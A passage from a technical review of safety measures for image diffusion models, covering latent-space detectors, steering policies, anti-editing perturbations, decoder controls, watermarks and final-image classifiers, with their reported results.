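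However, the choice of heads may matter less than the explanation implies. Protecting 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable ones, gave a rate of 4% in the same test. The stable heads did better against one set of adversarial prompts, which succeeded 16% of the time after fine-tuning, versus 42% for random heads. But most of that gap existed before fine-tuning, when the rates were 10% and 34%. The experiment is better evidence for restricting which weights an edit can change than for protecting those particular heads.

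Jun Li and colleagues offer no general guarantee against someone deliberately training the concept back into the model, and they describe this as an unsolved problem for all methods that change the weights. Zheng and colleagues exclude such retraining from the threats that OPSD-Erase is meant to withstand.

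## The case for checking the unfinished image in latent space

A detector that reads the latent partway through denoising can check a picture as it forms and, if it finds unsafe content, stop the run before the remaining steps. A prompt filter runs before there is any picture to examine, and a classifier on the finished picture runs only after generation is complete. Unlike steering or concept erasure, the detector leaves every picture it accepts unchanged.

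One reason to examine the picture as well as the prompt is that the same prompt can produce a safe or an unsafe picture, depending on the random seed. In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2026) gave SDXL a prompt beginning "She traced her fingers along his bare flesh". One seed produced a harmless close-up of hands, and another produced a picture that their labelling model classed as sexual. They also generated pictures from I2P prompts, using ten seeds for each prompt. 32% of the pictures were unsafe, but 83% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture. So for more than half of the prompts, no single label on the text would be right for all ten pictures.

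Because the latent is mostly noise early in the run, researchers have tried several other signals.

### Reading the denoiser's features

Mingrui Liu and colleagues' detector, Wukong, reads features from a U-Net just before its last cross-attention layer, at step 10 by default. It reuses that layer's matrices to match positions in the picture with seven words for unwanted content, such as "violence" and "sexual", instead of the words in the prompt. The positions that match a word best contribute most to that word's feature vector. A small trained network turns the seven vectors into probabilities, and the run stops if any probability exceeds 0.5.

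With SDXL, Wukong classified 94.5% of cases correctly on prompts like those in its training set and 85.8% on I2P. The most accurate of seven text filters scored 76.1% and 74.9%. Liu and colleagues say Wukong's accuracy is comparable to that of image classifiers, but their comparison does not include any. Wukong took about 1.9 seconds, whereas finishing the image and then classifying it took over 10.

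Wukong relies on cross-attention layers, which diffusion transformers usually lack. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, use a signal that both kinds of denoiser can provide. Their method, CSTI, takes the activations H of one intermediate layer from the two passes of classifier-free guidance and subtracts them:

D = H(with prompt) − H(without prompt)

Both passes start from the same latent, so D isolates the prompt's effect on the network. For each channel, CSTI records the mean of D over all positions and its root mean square, √(mean of D²). If D is 0.4, −0.4, 0.2 and −0.2 at a channel's four positions, the mean is 0, as if the prompt had no effect, but the root mean square is about 0.32. CSTI detected 94.5% of unsafe prompts on average using both statistics, compared with 85.9% using the mean alone and 82.6% using the root mean square alone.

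CSTI collects these statistics at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, compresses them to 128 numbers and computes a risk score by logistic regression. Each combination of generator and unwanted concept needs its own fit, using 144 examples of the concept and 256 safe ones, none of which are attack prompts. CSTI compares the risk score with the scores of another 200 safe prompts and stops the run if no more than 14 of them scored at least as high. If future safe prompts resemble those 200, this rule keeps the expected false-alarm rate at or below 7.5%.

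Yanchun Li and colleagues compared detectors for nudity and violence on five generators, setting each detector's threshold so that it stopped 5% of harmless prompts. CSTI caught 92% to 96% of unsafe prompts, and Wukong caught 76% to 87%. Wukong did worst on the two diffusion transformers, which the researchers had to adapt it for. Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones were harder to classify. After the researchers tuned CSTI on 200 prompts from a benchmark of these lookalikes, it still stopped 5.3% of the benchmark's remaining prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

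These results measure how well CSTI detects unsafe prompts, so stopping a run on such a prompt counts as a success even if the picture would have been harmless. They are weaker evidence that CSTI can detect content the prompt does not ask for, especially since the signal it uses is the prompt's own effect. CSTI also needs both predictions, and generators with distilled guidance do not compute both.

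### Classifying the clean-latent estimate

InGuard's detector is an image classifier with 89 million parameters that takes the clean-latent estimate as input. It has a new first layer that accepts latent channels instead of red, green and blue, and separate outputs for sexual content, gore and the five controlled characters.

The developers train the detector in two stages because labelled latents are slow to produce. In the first stage, a frozen classifier receives ordinary photographs, while the detector receives the same photographs as latents and learns to match the classifier's internal features. Preparing each latent this way takes 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. In the second stage, the detector learns from safety-labelled estimates of the clean latent, taken from real generation runs. Each of these takes 5 to 28 seconds to produce.

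To measure detection, *InGuard* uses the F1 score. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe, recall is the share of unsafe pictures that the detector flags, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With 5,000 labelled examples from Z-Image-Turbo, the first training stage raised the average F1 over the three categories from 86.6% to 90.2%. Without that stage, the detector needed 20,000 examples to do as well. With 50,000 examples, the benefit shrank to 0.8 points.

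The next table compares the latent detector with a similar classifier that receives the finished picture.

| Generator | When the latent check runs | Share of steps completed | F1 below the image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | After 4 of 9 steps | 44% | 0.26 points |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | After 5 of 10 steps | 50% | 0.83 points |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | After 5 of 10 steps | 50% | 0.90 points |
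| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | After 5 of 10 steps | 50% | 0.38 points |
| InternVL-U | After 9 of 20 steps | 45% | 1.71 points |

Waiting for the finished picture would therefore have improved detection only slightly. The image classifier also makes mistakes, with an F1 of 93.1% on Z-Image-Turbo, so the small gap between the two does not mean the latent detector is nearly perfect.

The complete InGuard system, which also classifies and edits prompts, blocked the request or returned a safe picture in 97.9% to 98.8% of cases. A conventional combination of prompt and image filters did so in 97.0% to 98.8%. Benign disturbance was 2.6% to 4.5% for InGuard and 9.3% to 10.6% for the conventional filters. The latent detector may account for little of that difference, because the conventional system refused every prompt it flagged, while InGuard edited many flagged prompts and continued. Wang and colleagues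 did not measure how much each component contributed.

### What an early stop saves

Stopping a request after 5 of 10 steps saves half of its denoising, but there is no saving on requests that pass. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests of 10 steps each and the detector stops 20 of them halfway. This saves 20 × 5 = 100 steps out of 10,000, or 1%, and the detector has to run on all 1,000 requests. The total saving depends mostly on how many requests are unsafe.

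*InGuard* reports saving 50% to 55.6% of the denoising steps on intercepted requests, but states that this is not a measured time saving. The figure excludes the text encoder, prompt editing, the detector and the decoder.

Yanchun Li and colleagues found that stopping at step 15 of 50 shortened a run from 2.7 to 0.8 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 62.4 to 23.5 seconds on Z-Image. Across the five generators, it cut run time by 61% to 72%, close to the 70% of steps skipped. These figures cover only the runs that CSTI stopped.

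### Converting latents with a linear map

InGuard needs a separate detector for each generator. FlowGuard, which Yang and colleagues developed, uses one detector for all of them by first turning every latent into a small, rough picture. The generator's own decoder could do this, but running it repeatedly during denoising is expensive. FlowGuard replaces it with an affine map:

x̂ = Wz + b

Here z is the latent, x̂ is the rough picture, and W and b are learned separately for each generator. Fitting them means minimising the average of

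‖Wz + b − D(z)‖²

where D(z) is the real decoder's picture, reduced in size. The expression is quadratic in W and b, so the fit has no poor local minimum in which to get stuck. Yang and colleagues justify the approximation by the decoder's smoothness. Close to any given latent, a smooth function is almost linear, with an error that grows at most with the square of the distance.

The smallest of these maps has only 12 weights, one for each combination of four latent channels and three colours. For example, if a latent cell has the values (1.0, −0.5, 0.2, 0.4), the weights for red are (0.3, 0.2, −0.1, 0.1) and the constant b is 0.5, then the red value is 0.5 + 0.30 − 0.10 − 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.72. As few as 100 latent–image pairs were enough to produce recognisable pictures of 128 × 128 pixels, although the main experiments used 2,000 pairs per generator. The colours are slightly off and the edges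 are blurred, but the subject is usually clear.

FlowGuard converts the current latent into a picture without first removing its noise, so the early pictures are very grainy. A low-pass filter removes some of the grain. It uses a Fourier transform to express the picture as a sum of waves, discards the waves that vary quickly from pixel to pixel, and converts the rest back. This keeps broad shapes but removes fine detail along with much of the noise. A stricter filter removes more noise but can blur away content that the detector needs.

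The detector then learns from these pictures in four stages. The first uses pictures from steps 30 to 49 of a 50-step run, when little noise remains, and the last uses steps 20 to 30. A version trained at a fixed noise level reached its best F1, 0.78, around steps 20 to 25 and fell to 0.67 at step 49, even though the pictures were much clearer by then. This version had probably learned patterns specific to the noise. With four-stage training, F1 rose from 0.75 at the earliest steps tested to 0.95 at the end.

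At step 20 of 50, FlowGuard's F1 was between 0.86 and 0.90 on the five generators that supplied its training pictures, and between 0.74 and 0.88 on four others. For those four, the developers fitted a new linear map but gave the detector no new safety labels. FlowGuard did worst on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, where it missed about a third of the unsafe pictures. F1 can also be high for a useless detector. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a ready-made classifier that flagged every picture scored 0.73, against FlowGuard's 0.74, although FlowGuard was right 80% of the time and the classifier only 58%.

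Yang and colleagues report that the linear map cut conversion time from 8.1 seconds to 0.2 seconds and peak memory by over 97%. That original time seems high for a single decoding, since Mingrui Liu and colleagues measured 0.46 seconds for SDXL's decoder on a less powerful graphics card. The time saved per check may therefore be smaller in other systems.

The low resolution also limits what the detector can find. A hate symbol 40 pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel picture is 5 pixels wide in the 128-pixel version, and the filter then blurs it further. Yang and colleagues do not report how detection varies with the size of the unsafe content. A sharper conversion would help the detector find small details that have already formed, but no early check can find details that appear later in the run.

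### Comparing the picture with reference images

A trained classifier recognises only the categories in its training data, which will not include a new film character or a private individual. Taniguchi, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE-Shield*, compare the emerging picture with reference images instead. An operator runs each reference image through an embedding model once and stores the resulting vectors, scaled to length 1, as the rows of a matrix R. During generation, the system decodes the clean-latent estimate with the generator's own decoder and computes its embedding e. The similarities to all the references are then

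s = R × e / ‖e‖

The run stops if the largest value in s exceeds a threshold. The operator can protect another person by adding a row to R, without retraining anything.

On Z-Image-Turbo, EDGE-Shield reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 after the first of nine steps. The decision took 0.45 seconds, compared with at least 2.1 for methods that wait for the finished picture. On Qwen-Image, it needed 25 of 50 steps to reach 0.84, and the decision took about 12 seconds instead of 22 or more. EDGE-Shield probably works earlier on Z-Image-Turbo because that model makes large jumps towards the finished picture, so its first estimate of the clean latent is already fairly clear. When Taniguchi and colleagues decoded the noisy latent instead of this estimate, detection on Z-Image-Turbo was no better than guessing for the first three steps. FlowGuard might therefore work earlier if it applied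 its linear map to the clean-latent estimate.

On one dataset, the area under the curve was 0.99 for both characters and faces. On a second, it was 0.83 for characters, 0.85 for faces and 0.65 for artistic styles. Styles scored lowest because two pictures in the same style can show entirely different things. The harmless test cases came from unrelated prompts, so the tests did not measure how often the system would confuse a protected character with a lookalike. The largest reference set had 140 entries, far fewer than a commercial service might need.

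### Adapting a detector to a new generator

EDGE-Shield is the easiest of these methods to move to a new generator, because it uses that generator's own decoder and requires no training. FlowGuard needs a new linear map, and CSTI needs about 400 partial runs for each unwanted concept, plus 200 to set the threshold. InGuard requires far more work. Generating its 50,000 training examples one at a time on a single processor would take about 3 days for Z-Image-Turbo and 16 days for HunyuanImage-2.1, at the speeds Wang and colleagues measured. An operator could start with fewer examples, but accuracy would be somewhat lower.

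A detector can only stop the run, whatever signal it uses. After a false alarm, a user with a legitimate request gets no picture, whereas steering might have returned a slightly altered one. The operator could restart with a different seed, since many prompts produce both safe and unsafe pictures, but that uses up some of the computation saved by stopping early.

### Training a steering policy with the same signal

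A latent detector's score can also guide a correction. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) train a small policy network to set how strongly to steer at each stage, while the generator's weights stay fixed. A second small network, the probe, uses the clean-latent estimate to predict how unsafe two existing classifiers would rate the decoded picture. Thousands of intermediate latents can then be scored during training without decoding each one.

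On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the policy acts every 5 steps of a 50-step run. It receives summary statistics of the latent and the predicted noise, together with the probe's score, and chooses a strength a between 0 and 1. The sampler then uses

new prediction = guided prediction − κ × a × d

where κ is a fixed scale and d is the part of the prompt's influence that points towards unsafe content. To find d, the method compares how far the prompt and a description of unsafe content each move the denoiser's prediction. Where both move a value in the same direction, and the unsafe description moves it by at least 0.05, d is the smaller of the two movements. Elsewhere d is zero.

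In the earlier example for Safe Latent Diffusion, the prediction was 0.20 without a prompt, 0.30 with the prompt and 0.32 for the unwanted concept. The movements from the first value are 0.10 and 0.12, so d = 0.10. Reversing all the signs gives d = −0.10, an equal correction in the opposite direction, whereas Safe Latent Diffusion would make none.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase its reward. After each intervention, the reward is the drop in the probe's score, minus penalties for strong corrections and for moving the latent away from its original path. A final reward is given for a safe, attractive picture that matches the prompt.

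The unsafe-output rate on ordinary I2P prompts fell from 41% to 21%, the same as with SAFREE, which edits prompt embeddings. On adversarial prompts it fell from 49% to 17%, against 20% for SAFREE, so the safety advantage is small. FID was also better, at 15.8 against 17.1. The main safety scores come from the same two classifiers that supplied the training signal. Han and Lee ran an additional check with Q16, which was not used in training.

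The rewards during the run mattered more. In a separate comparison, removing them raised the unsafe-output rate from 19% to 31% on ordinary prompts and from 17% to 29% on adversarial ones. A reward given only at the end provides the policy with little information about which of its interventions helped.

Repeated intervention can also counter changes made during generation. Han and Lee started with a harmless prompt, then switched to an unsafe one halfway through and altered the latent. With their method in place, 33% of the pictures were unsafe, against 58% with Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting and 68% with SAFREE. When the switch came with only 15 steps left, the rate with their method rose to 48%. A single check at step 10 or 15 would have come before either switch. However, an attacker who can alter the latent during a run may also be able to disable the policy. Attacks aimed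 at the probe and policy together raised the share of unsafe cases that the probe missed from 4% to 17%.

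## The case for acting at the encoder, the decoder and the finished picture

A picture enters the latent space only through the encoder and leaves it only through the decoder. A measure at the encoder therefore applies to every photograph a user wants to edit, regardless of the instruction. A measure at the decoder or on the finished picture applies to everything the generator produces.

The finished picture is also what people see. In the hosted services that *RAPID* (2026) describes, the provider keeps the latents and the user receives only the decoded image. A classifier that runs after decoding can examine that image directly instead of estimating what it will show.

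### Protecting a photograph from editing

An instruction-based editor first shrinks the user's photograph to its working size. According to *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), people typically share photographs of 10 to 30 megapixels, while current editors work at 0.25 to 4. The encoder turns the smaller copy into a latent. The denoiser generates the new picture from this latent and the instruction, so if the latent misrepresents the photograph, the edit is based on the wrong picture.

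Protective perturbations make use of this. Before publishing a photograph, its owner adds a faint pattern that changes the pixels slightly but the latent a great deal. A common limit is 4/255 per colour value, so a value of 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can become anything from 116 to 124. Software finds the pattern by gradient ascent. In each round it calculates how every pixel value x affects an objective L, moves the value a small step η in the direction that raises L, and trims any change that exceeds the limit:

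new x = clip(x + η × sign(∂L/∂x))

Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, describe two common objectives. The textural loss moves the photograph's latent E(x) towards the latent of an unrelated picture y:

L = −‖E(x) − E(y)‖²

The semantic loss is the denoiser's own training error. Raising it is meant to make the denoiser fail on this photograph.

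A simplified calculation shows how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose one latent value is a weighted sum of the 192 colour values in its 8 × 8 block, with weights of +0.05 or −0.05. If every colour value changes by 4/255 in the direction of its weight, the effects add up to 192 × 0.05 × 4/255 = 0.15. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change is √192 × 0.05 × 4/255 = 0.01.

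### Why the encoder is the fragile part

Xue and colleagues found that perturbations based on the semantic loss work mainly by distorting the latent, even though that loss targets the denoiser. They examined three protection methods, including AdvDM, which uses the semantic loss alone. In all three, the latent changed much more than the pixels, up to ten times as much after the researchers put both changes on a common scale.

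Xue and colleagues also passed protected photographs through the encoder and decoder without any denoising. The resulting images had the same blurring, garish colours or foreign patterns as the failed edits. Finally, they skipped the encoder and perturbed the latent directly, with a limit nearly ten times the one for pixels, and the denoiser still predicted plausible noise. They concluded that calculating gradients through the denoiser was mostly wasted effort. Leaving out that step doubled the speed of protecting an image and halved the memory needed, without weakening the protection.

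If the encoder is the weak point, a generator without one should be hard to disturb. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, tested this by computing perturbations against latent models and against models that denoise pixels directly. They scored the edited pictures by FID, where higher is worse. With perturbations limited to 8/255, FID rose from 44 to 178 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. For two pixel-based models, it rose from 109 to 110 (Guided Diffusion) and from 186 to 188 (the first stage of DeepFloyd IF).

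The type of denoiser doesn't explain this difference. DiT, a latent model with a transformer denoiser, was also vulnerable, with its FID rising from 131 to 186. Xue and Chen suggest that pixel-based models are more robust because their denoisers have learned to work with noisy input, and the sampler adds far more noise to the photograph than the perturbation does.

Two papers from 2025 support the same explanation. In *CAT*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared nine protection methods with random noise under the same limit, and every method moved the latent further than the noise did. When they trained a generator to memorize a single protected photograph, the denoiser learned the distorted latent about as accurately as a normal one. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, small experiments by Yang, Cao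 and colleagues (2025) also found that attacks were much less effective when they could not use the encoder. In a pixel-based U-Net, the disturbance grew in the middle of the upsampling layers but largely disappeared before the output.

### Whether the protection survives resizing

Most protection methods compute the pattern at one fixed size, but the owner doesn't know how far an editor will shrink the photograph. The height and width of a 12-megapixel photograph could shrink by a factor of about 1.7 to 7.

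A pattern computed at full size resembles random noise from one pixel to the next, so shrinking the image averages most of it away. In Guo and colleagues' analysis, shrinking the width and height by a factor of s leaves about 1/s² of the pattern's energy, or a sixteenth at s = 4. A pattern computed on a smaller copy survives better, but it works well only if the editor uses a similar size. Averaging over random sizes during the calculation helps at medium sizes, but the pattern remains weak at the smallest and largest.

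Their method, SRIM, concentrates on whichever size currently has the weakest protection. For a 12-megapixel photograph it chooses six sizes that cover the whole range. In each of 200 rounds it shrinks the photograph to one of them and increases

D = ‖E(shrunk protected photograph) − E(shrunk original)‖ / ‖E(shrunk original)‖

SRIM chooses sizes with a low D more often. It took about three minutes per photograph on one graphics card.

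The next table compares SRIM with Mist, the strongest of the older methods on average across sizes. Each score is the LPIPS distance between an edit of the protected photograph and the same edit of the original, at the tested size where protection was weakest. A higher score means more disruption.

| Editor | Mist, computed at one megapixel | Mist, averaged over sizes | SRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein 4B | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
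| FLUX.2-klein 9B | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| FLUX.2-dev | not tested | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

A practical advantage of targeting the encoder is that one protected copy of each photograph served for all three FLUX.2 editors, since they share an encoder and SRIM never uses a denoiser. The protection was weaker on FLUX.2-dev, which has by far the largest denoiser, though that editor also used more steps and stronger guidance.

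SRIM's pattern is easier to notice than Mist's under the same limit. When Guo and colleagues adjusted the methods to be equally visible, SRIM still disrupted edits about twice as much as the best older method.

But a disrupted edit can still succeed. In *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to judging protection by how different the two edits look. The owner needs to know whether the edit follows the forger's instruction, and a picture can differ in every detail and still be a convincing forgery. Guo and colleagues' results do not rule out this objection. On FLUX.2-klein 4B, CLIP's vectors for the two edits still had an average similarity of 0.86 under SRIM. The test instructions were also harmless, such as turning a scene into snowy winter, so the experiments did not measure how often a malicious edit of a person would fail.

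The photograph's owner also has to apply this kind of protection before publication and needs access to the editor's encoder. Developers of open editors publish their encoders, but a closed service may not. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) reduces the effort with a single pattern that works for many photographs and can be applied without a graphics card. Qwen-Image-Edit also receives the photograph through a vision-language model, which a distorted latent does not affect, and Guo and colleagues did not test that editor. Determined users can also defeat existing protections, as Peng and colleagues and others have shown.

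For an operator, the more direct measure is to run an ordinary image classifier on the upload and refuse explicit photographs before the encoder runs. This doesn't prevent someone from turning a harmless portrait into a nude, because the upload contains nothing explicit.

### What the decoder settles

The decoder adds texture, fine detail and exact colour to a scene that the latent already contains. Even the small linear maps that Yang and colleagues built for FlowGuard can turn the latent into a recognisable picture without the decoder.

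This makes the decoder a poor place to change what a scene depicts. To clothe a naked figure, it would have to generate fabric that follows the pose, casts plausible shadows and suits the setting, in a single pass and usually without the prompt. The denoiser is built for that kind of work and does it over many steps.

The change would also conflict with the decoder's training, which rewards it for reproducing whatever the latent represents. Because the decoder runs for every picture, any loss of quality would also affect harmless faces and landscapes.

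A decoder can more plausibly withhold a picture, by returning a blurred or black one. No published method appears to train a latent diffusion decoder to do this for unsafe content. The overview of safety measures by Poppi and colleagues covers changes to the U-Net, the embeddings and the text encoder, but none to the image decoder. (They use the term "decoding-time" for some methods, meaning methods that act during denoising.)

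#### Decoders that respond to the user's access rights

In the closest existing work, *Beyond Semantic Prompts*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to return a clear picture to paying subscribers, a blurred preview to trial users and a black square to everyone else.

The provider's server adds special words to the prompt according to the user's status. A small network classifies the prompt into one of three cases and sets the filters in two modules added to the decoder. During training, the target for each latent was the original decoder's picture, a blurred copy of it or plain black, depending on the case.

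*PCDiff* (2025) also adds layers to the decoder, so that someone who steals the model cannot get good pictures from it.

In principle, the same mechanism could respond to an unsafe-content score instead of a subscription. An operator who has such a score can already refuse by not running the decoder, so building the refusal into the weights would matter mainly when someone else runs the model. It would save almost no computation, because all the denoising is finished before the decoder runs.

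#### Related methods in other kinds of model

Some researchers have made encoder–decoder models, which encode a picture and then rebuild it, forget particular pictures. In *Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) modified such models to do badly on a chosen set of pictures, with negligible loss of quality on the rest. *Controllable Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models via ε-Constrained Optimization* (2024) pursues the same two goals for models that receive only a cropped part of a picture. Both papers define what to forget as a set of data, which suits a request to delete someone's photographs better than it suits a rule against violence.

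Autoregressive generators, which build a picture by predicting one token after another, have something closer to a safe decoder. Each token stands for a vector in a fixed list called a codebook, and a decoder turns the sequence of vectors into pixels. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) edits the codebook. The generator itself classifies some of its pictures as harmful and rewrites their prompts to be safe. The method averages the differences between the codebook vectors used for the harmful and the safe pictures, extracts the main directions of that difference, and subtracts each codebook vector's component along them. This is similar to what SAFREE does to prompt tokens. Further training then repairs picture quality without using the removed directions.

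This edit does not transfer directly to latent diffusion, where the latent consists of continuous numbers and there is no codebook to clean. It also changes what the generator produces as well as how the result is decoded, because the generator receives each chosen vector as input for its next prediction.

### Marks that identify a picture's source

The decoder is a much better place to add a hidden mark, because it already controls the fine detail where a mark can be hidden. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a decoder so that every picture it produces contains the same 48-bit signature.

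They first trained a pair of networks, one to hide a message in a picture and one to extract it after cropping, compression and similar changes. They kept only the extractor. Then they adjusted the decoder to minimise

L_m + λ × L_i

where L_m measures errors in the extracted signature, L_i measures the visible difference from the original decoder's picture, and λ was 2. This took about a minute on one graphics card and fewer than 500 pictures. Because the denoiser stays the same, the method works for generation, editing and filling in missing parts.

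To test a picture, the extractor reads 48 bits and counts how many match the signature. In an unmarked picture each bit should match by chance half the time. The probability that at least 41 match is

[C(48, 41) + C(48, 42) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 0.0000003

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 48. A threshold of 41 therefore allows seven wrong bits and still flags fewer than one unmarked picture in a million.

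With a stricter threshold, set for one false alarm per billion pictures, Fernandez and colleagues detected 99% of unaltered pictures, 84% of those cropped to a tenth of their area, and 65% of those cropped, brightened and compressed. They calculated the false-alarm rates from the formula because measuring such rare events directly would take billions of pictures.

A provider can also give each customer a decoder with a different signature. Fernandez and colleagues estimated that, with 100,000 customers, they could identify the right one for 98% of unaltered pictures and 40% of pictures after the combined changes. The threshold has to rise with the number of customers, because each additional signature adds another chance of an accidental match.

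#### Marks in the starting noise

A provider can also mark a picture before denoising begins by choosing a starting latent with a hidden structure, since any sufficiently random latent will produce a picture. *MarkDiffusion* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of method. Tree-Ring puts a pattern of rings into the Fourier transform of the starting noise. Gaussian Shading generates the noise from a secret key.

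To read a Tree-Ring or Gaussian Shading mark, the provider encodes the picture and runs the sampler backwards to estimate the starting noise. It then looks for Tree-Ring's rings in the noise, or compares the noise with the key for Gaussian Shading. Running the sampler backwards requires many runs of the denoiser, whereas Stable Signature needs one pass through a small extractor. But marking the noise requires no training and leaves the generator's weights unchanged.

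Pan and colleagues tested Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Both methods detected every unaltered marked picture at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is much higher than the rates in the Stable Signature tests. After compression, F1 was 0.85 for Tree-Ring and 0.98 for Gaussian Shading. After blurring, it was 0.66 for Tree-Ring and 0.76 for Gaussian Shading. If half the pictures carried a mark, a detector that flagged every picture would score 0.67, so Tree-Ring's result after blurring may be of little practical use.

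The denoiser can also add a watermark. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes a method that fine-tunes the U-Net to do this when the prompt contains a trigger word. Shi and colleagues' access system also uses the denoiser. It receives its 48-bit message as twelve special words in the prompt.

These marks don't restrict what a picture can show, so a marked picture of a beheading is as graphic as an unmarked one. They help after publication, by letting a website label generated pictures or a provider find the account behind an abusive one. Processing a picture can remove its mark, and people can forge marks.

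### Checking the finished picture

Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker that runs after decoding. Bumblebee, a software library with its own version of the checker, describes it as a CLIP-based model for detecting unsafe image content. CLIP's image network computes a vector e for the picture, and the checker compares this with stored vectors c₁, c₂ and so on, each of which represents an unwanted concept. It flags the picture if, for any concept i,

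(e · cᵢ) / (‖e‖ × ‖cᵢ‖) > θᵢ

The left side is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, and θᵢ is a threshold specific to that concept. With a threshold of 0.20, for example, a similarity of 0.23 would be enough. The comparison takes one pass through CLIP and a few multiplications.

According to *Making Stable Diffusion Safer for Third Parties*, a developer's guide from the model's first year, the default checker blocks only sexual content, replacing the picture with a black square, so it does not block gore or hateful symbols. Schramowski and colleagues chose not to use the checker in their experiments because it flagged too many harmless pictures.

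They used Q16 and NudeNet instead. Q16 was trained on photographs that people had rated from 1 (immoral) to 5 (praiseworthy), and an average rating below 2.5 counted as inappropriate. Those photographs included almost no explicit nudity, so Q16 detects pornography poorly, and NudeNet is used to detect it.

#### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can assess the whole scene against written rules. LlavaGuard, one such model fine-tuned for safety, rates a picture as safe or unsafe and assigns it to one of nine categories.

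| Checker | Basis of the decision | Content it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | Similarity to stored concept vectors | Sexual content |
| Q16 | Patterns learned from moral ratings of photographs | Broad, but weak on nudity |
| NudeNet | Exposed body parts | Nudity |
| LlavaGuard | The scene, judged against a list of safety categories | Nine categories, including sexual content |

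The share of images counted as unsafe can depend heavily on the classifier used. *TEA* (2026), a paper on concept erasure, applied NudeNet and LlavaGuard to the same images, which FLUX.1-dev had generated from MMA-Diffusion prompts without any safety measure. NudeNet flagged 67.9% of them, while LlavaGuard rated 11.5% as unsafe for sexual content or nudity.

Part of the explanation is that NudeNet reacts to skin. The published examples of pictures it still flagged after erasure show clothed people, with detections on their shoulders, midriffs and upper chests. LlavaGuard does not treat exposed skin on a clothed person as unsafe. But *TEA* does not compare either tool's results with human ratings, so LlavaGuard may also have missed pictures that many people would consider explicit. LlavaGuard's narrower definition of nudity also makes TEA's own remaining failures look less serious.

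Even two studies that use NudeNet may count different things. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia, but *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) also counts exposed breasts. It flags a picture when the highest probability for any listed body part is at least 0.50. A drop from 60% to 10% under one rule is therefore weak evidence about the rate under the other.

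For an operator, the main attraction of a vision-language model is that they can add a rule by writing a sentence, whereas extending NudeNet requires labelled pictures and training. Such a model may also be able to judge harms that depend on how people in a scene relate to one another, such as harassment. It takes more computation than a CLIP comparison, but a final check runs only once per picture. Han and Lee found that decoding a picture and scoring it with NudeNet and OpenAI's Moderation API gave reliable results but was too slow to repeat throughout denoising.

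Written words inside a picture require another kind of check. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) found that all the leading generators it tested would render offensive text, such as a slur on a sign, and that existing safety measures could not prevent this without badly damaging harmless text. A body-part detector cannot detect a slur, so a classifier would have to read the words. That is easiest in the finished picture, where the letters are sharp.

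#### What a final check adds

A final check may add little accuracy if an operator already has a latent detector trained for its generator, as the InGuard tests showed. But it can catch details that form late and content that an attacker introduces after the last latent check. The same image classifier also works for any generator, because they all produce pixels.

The weakness of a filter on the finished picture is that it can flag a picture only after all the computation to generate it is done. Dhoot and colleagues also object that filters at either end of the process can refuse a request or flag a picture but rarely supply an acceptable alternative.

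## Is harmful content one direction that can be removed?

A safety measure that changes a picture instead of refusing it needs a representation of what to remove. Many embedding and guidance methods compute this representation in advance and apply it to every prompt. SAFREE (Yoon et al.) projects risky tokens away from a single set of unsafe concepts, Safe Latent Diffusion steers away from a single list of terms, and DTVI (Tan et al.) subtracts the same seven directions from every prompt.

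These methods assume that unsafe meanings lie along one direction, or within one small subspace (the space spanned by a few directions), whatever the prompt. If so, an operator could estimate the subspace once from a short word list, without training anything, and remove it with a single matrix multiplication. Removing it might also block harms missing from the list. For this to work, the subspace must contain most unsafe meanings (coverage) and little of anything harmless (selectivity).

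### Coverage in the text encoder

*Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) tested both properties in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. A language model wrote 30 words or short phrases for each of I2P's seven categories, such as "overdose" for self-harm and "corpse" for shocking content. It also wrote harmless lists of the same size for comparison. The text encoder turned each entry into one vector of 768 numbers, and the researchers computed the main directions of each list's vectors.

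They first checked whether a category's subspace depends on the choice of phrases. They repeatedly drew two separate samples of phrases from a list, computed a subspace from each, and measured the overlap from 0 (no shared directions) to 1 (identical). The overlap for unsafe categories was 0.34 with five phrases per sample and 0.56 with ten. For harmless lists it was 0.37 and 0.62, so the unsafe subspaces were no more stable than the harmless ones.

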